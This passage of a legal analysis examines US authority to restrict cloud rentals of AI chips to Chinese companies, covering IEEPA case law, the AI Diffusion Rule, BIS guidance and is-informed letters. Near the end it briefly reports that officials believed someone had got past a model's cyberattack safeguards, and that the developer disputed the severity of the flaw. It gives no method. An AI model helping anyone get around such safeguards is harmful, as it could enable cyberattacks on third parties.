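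Another legal argument concerns the word "property". In August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) used IEEPA to sanction Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to make it hard to trace. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. The sanctions also covered Tornado Cash's "smart contracts", programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Developers can change some smart contracts, but nobody can alter or remove an immutable one, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains.

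A group of users sued and lost in the district court. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. It held that property must be capable of being owned, and that nobody could own the immutable contracts. The court also found that the software did not meet OFAC's own definition of property, which includes contracts and services, because it was neither, according to BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024).

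OFAC had asked the courts to defer to its definition. The Fifth Circuit refused because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Loper Bright* five months earlier that judges must interpret statutes for themselves, as Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* describes. An agency can no longer win such a case just by showing that its reading of an ambiguous statute is reasonable.

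A company challenging a ban on chip rentals could try the same objection. Customers use computing time as it is delivered and cannot store it. BIS treated cloud computing as a service in its 2009 opinion, and IEEPA's main grant of power does not mention services. Aolani, ByteDance's provider in Malaysia, has said that its customers have no claim over the chips.

The objection would probably fail. A provider owns the servers and can switch them off, whereas nobody could switch off the Tornado Cash contracts. The customer has a contractual right to a certain amount of computing, and lawyers have long treated such rights as property because their holders can sell or transfer them. If an American company rents servers in Virginia to ByteDance, ByteDance has an interest in the contract and in the money it pays, even though the servers may be wholly American. A rental is also plainly a service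 under OFAC's definition. Courts no longer automatically defer to that definition, but the government would not need it if the court accepted that the contract itself was property.

Past practice also favours the government. The Treasury has prohibited Americans from exporting services to Iran since 1995. In June 2024 it used IEEPA to ban supplying certain cloud-based services to anyone in Russia, including software that companies use to run their operations and design products. The ban was limited to software and to customers in Russia, so it did not cover renting chips to a Russian company's subsidiary elsewhere. But it shows that the Treasury already interprets IEEPA as covering cloud services.

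### The tariff case

In February 2025 Trump began using IEEPA to impose tariffs, which no president had done before. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and relied on the power to "regulate … importation". Two small businesses sued in the federal district court in Washington, while five others and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade. Both groups won in the lower courts, but those courts paused their rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided the cases, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). By then more than a year had passed, and the government had collected over $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

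The Supreme Court ruled six to three against the tariffs on 20 February, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. IEEPA lists nine things the President may do and does not mention tariffs or duties. The government could not name another statute in which the power to "regulate" something included taxing it. The government's reading would also have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional, since the same words apply to exports and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

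The two businesses the case is named after had sued in the wrong court. Only the Court of International Trade can hear suits arising from tariff laws, so the Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed. It ruled for the other plaintiffs. A ban on chip rentals would not involve a tariff, so a challenger could sue in an ordinary district court.

### The major questions doctrine

The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, a court expects clear words from Congress before it reads a statute as giving the President or an agency a power of vast economic or political significance. A claimed power can fail this test even if it fits the statute's literal words. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the authority to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not allow a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans. In 2023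 it held that the power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not allow the cancellation of $430 billion in debt.

The doctrine has no fixed test. Judges consider how much is at stake, whether anyone has used the statute this way before, and whether the power fits the role of the official claiming it. They are especially suspicious when an agency claims a huge new power under an old or obscure provision.

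Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine to the tariffs. The government had asked for exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs, and Roberts rejected both. But he limited his reasoning on foreign affairs to tariffs, a power the Constitution gives to Congress alone in peacetime, and left aside "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about the doctrine's basis. Gorsuch thinks it protects Congress's constitutional powers, so he requires explicit authority. Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute in context and may accept less obvious signs of what Congress meant.

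Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation already ruled out the tariffs, so the doctrine was unnecessary. Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that Congress had clearly authorised the tariffs and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs anyway.

So no majority endorsed applying the doctrine to IEEPA, and none exempted foreign affairs from it. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine "appears more tenuous" after the ruling. A challenger to a rental ban could still raise the doctrine, but could count on at most three justices to apply it, and only if they found that the ban was an extraordinary use of IEEPA.

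That would be difficult, because all the main opinions describe controls on foreign transactions as normal. The majority gives "blocking imports" and "prohibiting transactions" as examples of what IEEPA allows. Kagan combined the statute's verbs with its objects and counted 99 possible actions. Apart from the claimed power to impose tariffs, all of them place penalties, restrictions or controls on foreign commerce. Jackson concluded from the legislative history that Congress wanted the President to be able to freeze and control transactions in foreign property. Kavanaugh complained that under the ruling a President could block every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff.

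These remarks do not bind later courts on chip rentals, and Roberts added that the Court was not attempting to define the "metes and bounds" of the power to regulate imports. But the remarks suggest that the ruling helps a ban more than it harms one, and that the government should rely on the power to "prohibit" transactions. The ruling would be a serious obstacle if the government instead let Chinese companies rent chips in return for a share of the revenue, because such a charge would look much more like a tax.

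### A ban on renting chips to Chinese companies

Suppose the President declared an emergency over China's military use of AI and prohibited Americans from renting large amounts of computing power to companies with Chinese parents. The government's best argument would be that presidents have always used IEEPA to block transactions with foreigners. They have invoked it more than 70 times, by Kavanaugh's count. The majority in *Learning Resources* itself cites a 1995 order that prohibited transactions with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. A rental is a commercial transaction between an American company and a foreign customer, and a ban, unlike a tariff, would raise no revenue.

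A challenger would do better to rely on the exception for information. An AI model is a file of numbers. The customer sends training data to the rented servers and downloads the finished file, and the data and the file are both information in the everyday sense. The purpose of a ban would be to stop Chinese companies from obtaining such files. In the TikTok case Nichols considered the purpose and effect of the restrictions as well as their form, so the challenger could argue that the government was indirectly regulating exports of information.

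The government could respond by citing OFAC's rules for Iran, which exclude from the exception any material that is "not fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. A model does not exist when the customer rents the chips to train it. Nichols did not decide whether that rule deserved deference, because TikTok users could post videos they had already finished, so the rule would not have helped the government. The government could also cite *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which a man who traded in Cuban posters challenged restrictions on travel to Cuba. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him, accepting the Treasury's view that travel was too tangential to importing posters. But that court deferred to the agency, and another court might not do so after *Loper Bright*.

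IEEPA's exception also doesn't cover exports that the government controlled under certain provisions of the old Export Administration Act. Congress repealed most of that act in 2018, but the government could argue that IEEPA's reference to it now covers controls under the replacement act, ECRA.

The government would probably win on a ban limited to training. Almost everything a computer produces is information, so the challenger's reading would also prevent the President from using IEEPA to ban sales of computers. Nichols rejected a similar warning about the consequences of his reading, but TikTok, unlike a training cluster, existed mainly to carry material that Congress had expressly protected.

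A ban would be more vulnerable if it also covered chips that run a finished chatbot for American users. Those users exchange text and images with a service abroad, so they could bring First Amendment claims, as the WeChat users did. The government would then need evidence about the particular service, since Beeler and Nichols both found the general evidence about China stronger than the evidence about the apps. The government could reduce the risk of such claims by exempting services for American users.

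The wording of an executive order also affects which claims can be brought under the APA. In 2020 Trump left Commerce to choose the prohibited transactions, which allowed TikTok to challenge the Secretary's reasoning. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the APA, so a president could avoid some of these claims by writing the ban into the order itself. But a ban on cloud access to AI chips needs technical thresholds, exemptions and a licensing process, and an agency would almost certainly have to write them.

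A narrow ban on American providers would therefore have a good chance of surviving in court, but it would leave out many companies that rent chips to Chinese customers. Most IEEPA sanctions do not cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and Congress had to pass a separate statute in 2012 to extend the Iran sanctions to them. If reports of its ownership are correct, Aolani is not an American company, and its servers are in Malaysia. The government could argue that American-designed chips remain under US jurisdiction abroad, as it did when the EAR rested on IEEPA, but those rules mostly concerned moving items and releasing technology. The Treasury could instead threaten to put Aolani on its sanctions list. A listing would cut the company off from dollar payments and from American suppliers, including Nvidia.

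## The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal by press release

In January 2025, BIS tried to control some cloud rentals under ECRA, without using emergency powers. When it revised its chip controls in October 2023, it had acknowledged that Chinese customers might weaken them by renting computing power, and wrote that it was still considering how to respond. A Sheppard Mullin lawyer took this as an admission that the controls did not cover IaaS at the time (*Throwing Away the Toaster*, National Law Review, 2025).

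BIS responded with an interim final rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, and BIS published it in the Federal Register on 15 January. In a notice on its website, BIS (2025) gave companies 120 days from publication, until 15 May, to comply, and a year to meet some security requirements.

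### Licences for the whole world

The rule required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, and then exempted many sales. The exemptions depended on where the buyer was and where it or its parent had its headquarters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes three categories of country:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could get chips almost without restriction, through a new licence exception.
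- China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The existing tight restrictions stayed in place.
- Every other country, including India, Israel, Malaysia and much of Eastern Europe. Buyers there needed a licence unless they bought small quantities or BIS had approved them in advance.

BIS set the quantities in total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, which regulators can add up across chips. A Malaysian company could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips by the White House's estimate. With advance approval, it could have bought the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips through 2027. Aolani's planned cluster of about 36,000 chips for ByteDance would therefore have needed advance approval or an individual licence.

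### From rented chips to exported models

BIS could not easily treat renting chips as an export, since no item moves to the customer. But a customer that trains an AI model on rented chips usually wants to take away the model, which is a file, so BIS decided to control that file.

The rule created a classification number, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, which determine how it responds. BIS would review licence applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them.

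The regulatory text, which the policy database reproduces in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), linked cloud services to this control in four steps:

1. The weights counted as technology, so sending them from one country to another was an export or a reexport under ECRA.
2. BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad, if the data centre that produced them used chips subject to the EAR. It adapted a rule that it already applied to foreign factories, treating the data centre as the plant and the weights as its product.
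3. Some customers had their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, outside the United States and the 18 allies. If a provider helped such a customer train a 4E091 model, BIS assumed a "substantial risk" that the weights would go to a country for which they needed a licence.
4. If they went there without one, the provider might have "aided and abetted" the violation. BIS expected the provider to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, to apply for the licence or tell the customer to get one.

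Suppose ByteDance had trained such a model on Aolani's servers and planned to download it in Beijing. On the usual reading of the older law, Aolani was selling a service and not exporting anything. Under the new rule, the download would have been a reexport from Malaysia to China. BIS would probably have refused a licence, and Aolani could have been liable for aiding a violation if the download went ahead without one. This was consistent with BIS's 2009 statement that a provider is not the exporter of data its customers download, because a company can be liable for aiding a violation without being the exporter.

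BIS put the warning to cloud providers in its list of "red flags", signs of trouble that an exporter must look into before going ahead. The Sheppard Mullin lawyer described the warning as a presumption that effectively restricted sales of computing to Chinese companies. It was weaker than a licence requirement for the rental itself, since a provider could question its customer and proceed if the answer was credible. The red flag concerned model weights leaving the country, so it did not clearly cover a customer who said the model would stay on Malaysian servers and serve users over the internet.

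The rule put a firmer condition on chips bound for allied countries. For example, before shipping to Japan under the new exception, a seller needed a signed certificate from the company that would own the chips. The owner had to promise not to use them to provide IaaS for training 4E091 models for companies headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allies, unless BIS gave permission. The seller had to file the certificate with BIS if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 chips at the White House's conversion rate. BIS had explained the same technique in 2009, when it said a condition on shipping a computer could limit who used it remotely.

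Even with full enforcement, much of Chinese companies' training would have escaped these controls. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, which would have exempted it whatever its size. The red flag covered only training, so a company could still have rented chips to run a finished chatbot.

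A large cluster could still reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The 36,000 B200 chips planned for Malaysia would pass it in about five weeks if they ran at 40 percent of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

### Two days before the deadline

Chip makers, AI companies and European Union officials objected to the rule from the start. The Sheppard Mullin lawyer wrote that the rule gave friendly countries such as Iceland and Israel no clear way to join the favoured group. Companies planning data centres in Malaysia, Brazil and India also lobbied the Trump administration to drop it.

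On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. It called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement. The comment period was still open. BIS received 67 comments on the rule but had not published a response to them before the announcement (BIS, 2025).

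Commerce wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule, but in the PDF version of the announcement it wrote that it had "initiated" one. The PDF was more accurate, because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026 as part of the remote access rule. BIS wrote in the remote access rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

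The Sheppard Mullin lawyer pointed out that, after the announcement, anyone who had lawfully obtained advanced chips could immediately go back to renting them out to train models for Chinese companies, without worrying about where the model weights went. BIS issued guidance the same day that covered some of what the rule had restricted.

### What companies could rely on

In June 2025, a company that wanted to ship chips to a locally owned data centre in Malaysia had only Commerce's public promise not to enforce the licence requirement, because no regulation had removed it. The law firm Pillsbury warned in 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that companies would have to weigh the risk of ignoring it.

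The risk came mainly from a future administration. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so the June 2025 shipment could be prosecuted until June 2030, during the next presidential term. The formal rescission does not necessarily remove that risk, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hark* (1944) that the government could prosecute a violation committed while a regulation was in force, even after revoking the regulation.

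Pillsbury also pointed to General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which bars anyone who knows that an item has been part of a violation from nearly all dealings with it, including using, storing, financing and servicing it. In theory, an unlicensed shipment could therefore have created legal risk for the data centre's lenders and repair contractors as well as for the seller.

A company facing such a case could argue that it had relied on the press release. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed a company to defend itself by showing that the responsible agency had misled it about what the law required. Commerce had said only that it would not enforce the rule, not that the shipments were lawful, but it had also described the rule's requirements in the past tense. In any case, a prosecution for conduct the government had openly encouraged was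 always unlikely.

Companies were also unsure about the parts of the rule that helped them. The rule had created a licence exception for sending chips to private manufacturers for development, production or storage, and exporters could not tell whether it was still in effect. Morrison Foerster describes a general "lack of clarity" about provisions that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations. BIS settled part of this in November 2026, when it removed 4E091 and several exceptions but kept the one for manufacturers. It also kept its authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination.

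### The Government Accountability Office's decision

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that Commerce's announcement might itself be a rule. On 19 November 2025 she asked GAO to decide whether it was one under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Under that act, an agency must send each new rule to both chambers of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before the rule can take effect, and Commerce had not sent them the press release.

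The act takes its definition of a rule from the APA. That definition covers an agency statement with "future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, so it includes much more than the regulations an agency publishes in the Federal Register. The act excludes rules about particular named parties, rules about agency management or personnel, and rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect outsiders.

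Commerce replied on 30 January 2026 that the press release was not final. The department said that it had only begun the process of repealing the rule, and that its statement about enforcement only informed the public how it would use its discretion. It cited *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), in which the federal appeals court in Washington held that companies could not sue over a staff letter because the letter was not the agency's final decision.

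GAO published its conclusions in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) on 12 May 2026, a year after the press release. It agreed that the planned rescission was not final, since Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule. But it found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final because Commerce had given its staff a definite order that applied to every exporter, without asking for comments or calling it a draft. *Soundboard* did not help Commerce because it concerned when a private party can sue, while the Congressional Review Act concerns what Congress can review.

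The harder question was whether the order substantially affected anyone outside the department. Commerce compared it to earlier enforcement decisions that GAO had not treated as reviewable rules, including a 2018 Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally. GAO answered that this policy had changed only prosecutors' priorities, not the immigration laws. It said a 2023 grace period for student loans was also different because borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accumulating. GAO found the order more similar to the credit union regulator's decision to stop requiring reports on overdraft fees, which it had classed as a rule in January 2026.

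This reasoning has some tension, because GAO accepted that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, so exporters had the same duties on paper as before, much like the student borrowers. GAO answered that the duties "no longer function in practice" when an agency refuses to enforce any of them against anyone. Commerce had weakened its own position by telling GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to claim that the decision was an internal matter.

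In GAO's view, the non-enforcement policy therefore could not lawfully take effect until Commerce sent it to Congress. Pillsbury concluded that no legally valid action had excused exporters from complying. But GAO is an arm of Congress and cannot compel a department to act. The Congressional Review Act also bars courts from reviewing an "omission" under it, and most courts have read this as blocking suits over an agency's failure to submit a rule. Opponents of the press release thus had to look to Congress for a remedy.

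### The vote that Congress could have held

Under the act, members of Congress have about 60 days after receiving a rule to introduce a joint resolution disapproving it. After 20 days, 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee. Senate debate is limited to ten hours, and a simple majority can pass the resolution. The House has no similar fast-track procedure. If both chambers pass the resolution and the President signs it, the rule loses its force, and the agency cannot issue another in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

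When an agency has not submitted a rule, the Senate counts the period for overturning it from the day the Congressional Record prints GAO's decision. Congress first used this procedure on an unsubmitted document in 2018, when it overturned a five-year-old Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans. On 18 May 2026 Warren had GAO's decision on the press release printed in the Congressional Record, which made the same procedure available for the press release.

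Neither chamber appears to have voted on the press release before BIS formally rescinded the rule in November. A resolution would have had little chance, because Democrats were in the minority in the Senate and Trump would have had to sign a resolution overturning his own administration's policy. In late April 2026, Democrats had used the act to force a vote on an immigration rule and lost 47 to 50, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Blocks Bid to Revive Automatic Work Permit Extensions* (2026).

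A successful resolution might also have achieved little. It would have cancelled the blanket policy, but BIS could still have decided case by case not to enforce the rule. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, although it left open whether they could act if an agency abandoned its legal duties altogether. Warren instead sought information. In July, she used a statutory power to demand records on the administration's failure to enforce chip controls on China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

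### The Affiliates Rule

BIS suspended a second major rule within weeks of issuing it, this time through a formal procedure. The rule concerned the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and other parties that need a licence to receive some or all items subject to the EAR. Until 2025, a listing did not automatically cover a company's legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

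On 30 September 2025 BIS published an interim final rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, that extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. The rule added their stakes together, so a joint venture would be covered if one listed company held 30 percent of it and another held 25 percent. It also counted indirect ownership. Exporters would have had to investigate who owned their customers, much as cloud providers must now do under the remote access rule.

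BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025, after 41 days, because of a trade truce with China. Trump and Xi Jinping had met in South Korea on 30 October, and China had agreed to suspend broad new controls on its exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In its Federal Register notice, BIS gave no reason for the suspension beyond a promise to keep evaluating national security and foreign policy interests. *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, links to an English report that also ties the suspension to the trade talks.

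BIS issued the suspension, or stay, as a final rule. It relied on ECRA's exemption from notice and comment, as it had for the Affiliates Rule, and did not consider the comments it had received. The stay temporarily removed the new provisions from the EAR and scheduled them to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Exporters were therefore much safer than under the AI Diffusion press release. A company that sold to an unlisted subsidiary during the stay did not violate the Affiliates Rule, because the rule was not part of the regulations at the time.

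BIS also sent the stay to Congress. ECRA exempts BIS's rules from the APA's procedures but not from the Congressional Review Act. On 5 March 2026, Warren introduced a resolution to disapprove the stay and so restore the restriction it had suspended, the U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 112* (2026). The resolution reached the Senate calendar on 30 April, and in July Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S.J.Res. 112* still listed it as waiting for action on the floor. Other members were trying the same approach with consumer-finance rules and guidance. The index of resolutions in govinfo's *Congressional Review Act* includes more than twenty from the spring of 2026 against their withdrawal.

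The provisions did not return in November 2026. On 5 November BIS filed another final rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolonged the stay until 10 January 2027. BIS again gave no reason, but the extension appears to be tied to trade talks with China. On 9 November China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, also for two months. The ministry said it was carrying out the consensus from the eighth round of talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports that those talks took place in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and that China extended a separate suspension for 11 American entities on the same terms.

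BIS issued both the AI Diffusion Rule and the Affiliates Rule without first taking public comment, and Commerce set both aside for reasons of policy or diplomacy before any judge had ruled on them. Exporters can count on the current stay only until 10 January, though BIS could extend it again with a few days' notice.

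## Guidance, letters and licence conditions in place of rules

On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a two-page statement covering some of the same transactions. The *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concerns chips and cloud services for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS called it an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It changed no regulation, and BIS did not ask for comments, because the statement relied on controls already in the EAR.

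### Controls that depend on knowledge

Those controls, which lawyers call "catch-all" controls, are in part 744 of the EAR. A seller needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that the item is for certain weapons of mass destruction, or for military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of those countries' armed forces. Section 744.6, which BIS had applied to cloud computing in its 2009 opinion, separately requires US persons to get a licence before supporting such work.

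BIS warned that three activities might need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau
- transferring chips that are already abroad to someone who will use them for such training
- any support or service by a US person that may assist such training.

In each case the company must also know that the finished model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, although awareness of a high probability is again enough. BIS warned exporters not to "self-blind". But a provider that rents chips to ByteDance may have no reason to think a Chinese intelligence unit will use the resulting chatbot. BIS had determined only that access to chips for training "has the potential to enable" such uses, which is a much lower standard.

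BIS made this less clear elsewhere in the statement by listing training for Chinese-headquartered companies among activities that may need a licence, without repeating the condition about the model's purpose. Lawyers advised caution. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* treats a Chinese-headquartered training customer as a red flag and warns that ignoring it could be enough for BIS to bring a case. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* expects BIS to use the statement in future prosecutions. An article in the National Law Review describes "new end-use controls", although BIS had not added any to the regulations.

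The statement took effect as soon as BIS published it, and it applied to chips that had already left the United States. It did not cover running a finished model, and BIS stopped short of saying that renting out a chip is itself an in-country transfer. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support military or weapons work, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". BIS can carry out that threat without proving knowledge, but the threat became less credible when BIS stopped adding companies to the list. By July 2026 it had added none since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global (2026).

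Ten months after the statement, Aolani and ByteDance were planning their much larger cluster in Malaysia. The statement may have discouraged more cautious companies, but it did not stop large rentals.

### Conditions on chips sold to China

BIS can also restrict remote access through the terms on which it grants licences. On 15 January 2026 it relaxed its policy on exporting certain chips to China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It made the change in a final rule, but the restrictions on remote users apply only to companies that seek a licence under the new policy. In its application, the seller must:

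- confirm that no military, military-intelligence or Entity List party will get remote access to the chips
- describe how the buyer will check its customers to prevent such access
- list the buyer's intended cloud customers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must also verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The buyer also may not give the barred parties remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, these conditions apply to models of any size and also cover the use of finished models over a network.

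BIS could impose these conditions without treating a rental as an export, because sending an H200 to China is itself an export under any reading of ECRA, and BIS may refuse a licence for it or attach conditions. BIS had used licence conditions in the same way for certain computers before 2009. A company that wants to sell chips to China also has little reason to challenge conditions that make the sale possible.

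BIS filed the rule on the afternoon of 13 January, and it took effect two days later. BIS expected the new policy to bring in only about 100 more licence applications a year, and the conditions cover only the chips in those applications. They do not apply to more powerful chips such as the B200, or to exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries, which still face a presumption of denial. The list of remote users lets BIS officials see who the customers are and refuse the application if they object, but being on the list does not stop a Chinese company from renting the chips.

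BIS depends largely on the buyer for this information. American officials can inspect a data centre in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. The list also shows the cloud company's intended customers at the time the seller applies, and those may change during the life of the chips.

### Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued a one-page notice about chip sales to Chinese companies for use in other countries. These sales had required a licence since November 2023, but BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains how the requirement's status became unclear.

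BIS originally placed the requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most advanced chips, into section 742.6 as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. When Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, sellers could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied. BIS said a year later that it did. On 17 June 2026 BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

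The guidance had a firm legal basis, because the text of section 742.6 required a licence for every destination, and BIS was only explaining which part it would enforce. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* notes that BIS could also bring cases on a strict liability basis, without proving what a seller knew, so it could penalise a seller for an honest mistake about who owned the buyer.

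Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes "industry-wide confusion" in the year before the guidance, which might have led companies to break the rules inadvertently. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been any gap in the controls, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). If BIS charged a company over a sale made that year, the agency's later need to clarify the point would support a defence that Commerce's announcement had misled the company.

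The guidance largely did not restrict remote access. BIS wrote that "bona fide operators of data centers" otherwise complying with the EAR could keep using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice", which reduced their risk under General Prohibition 10. But Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say how long the permission would last. The guidance also made renting relatively more attractive to Chinese companies, because it restricted buying chips abroad but not renting them from a non-Chinese provider such as Aolani.

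### "Is informed" letters

BIS can avoid having to prove that a company knew of a forbidden use by writing to the company about the risk. Under several provisions of part 744, a company needs a licence either when it knows of a forbidden use or when BIS informs it of an unacceptable risk of one. BIS may give this notice by amending the EAR or by contacting a single company. Officials can do so orally if they follow up in writing within two working days. Lawyers call the written notices "is informed" letters. A company that has received one can no longer argue that it did not know about the risk.

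On 26 August 2022 BIS used an is-informed letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. BIS published its first general chip controls six weeks later. Such letters are private and often precede public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A lawyer in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that the letters control items not on the public list and that BIS does not treat every company equally.

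A letter could restrict chip rentals in two ways. BIS could tell Nvidia or a server builder that it needs a licence to ship to a particular data centre, with the shipment as the export. Or BIS could use section 744.6 to tell an American cloud company that it needs a licence to serve a particular customer. In both cases BIS would have to find a risk connected with weapons or military intelligence. Either letter would bind only its recipient, so the data centre could look for another supplier and the customer for another cloud provider.

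### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted model Mythos 5. Three days later it received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

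The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the reason. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials believed someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. It said the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). An official also said the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release before it sent the letter,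 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter, unlike a licence application, had not needed approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments. "We don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process", he said.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. At the end of the month he lifted the remaining restrictions, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing them. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for Mythos and Fable, the two restricted models, and for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep these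 commitments.

### How the letter treated access over a network

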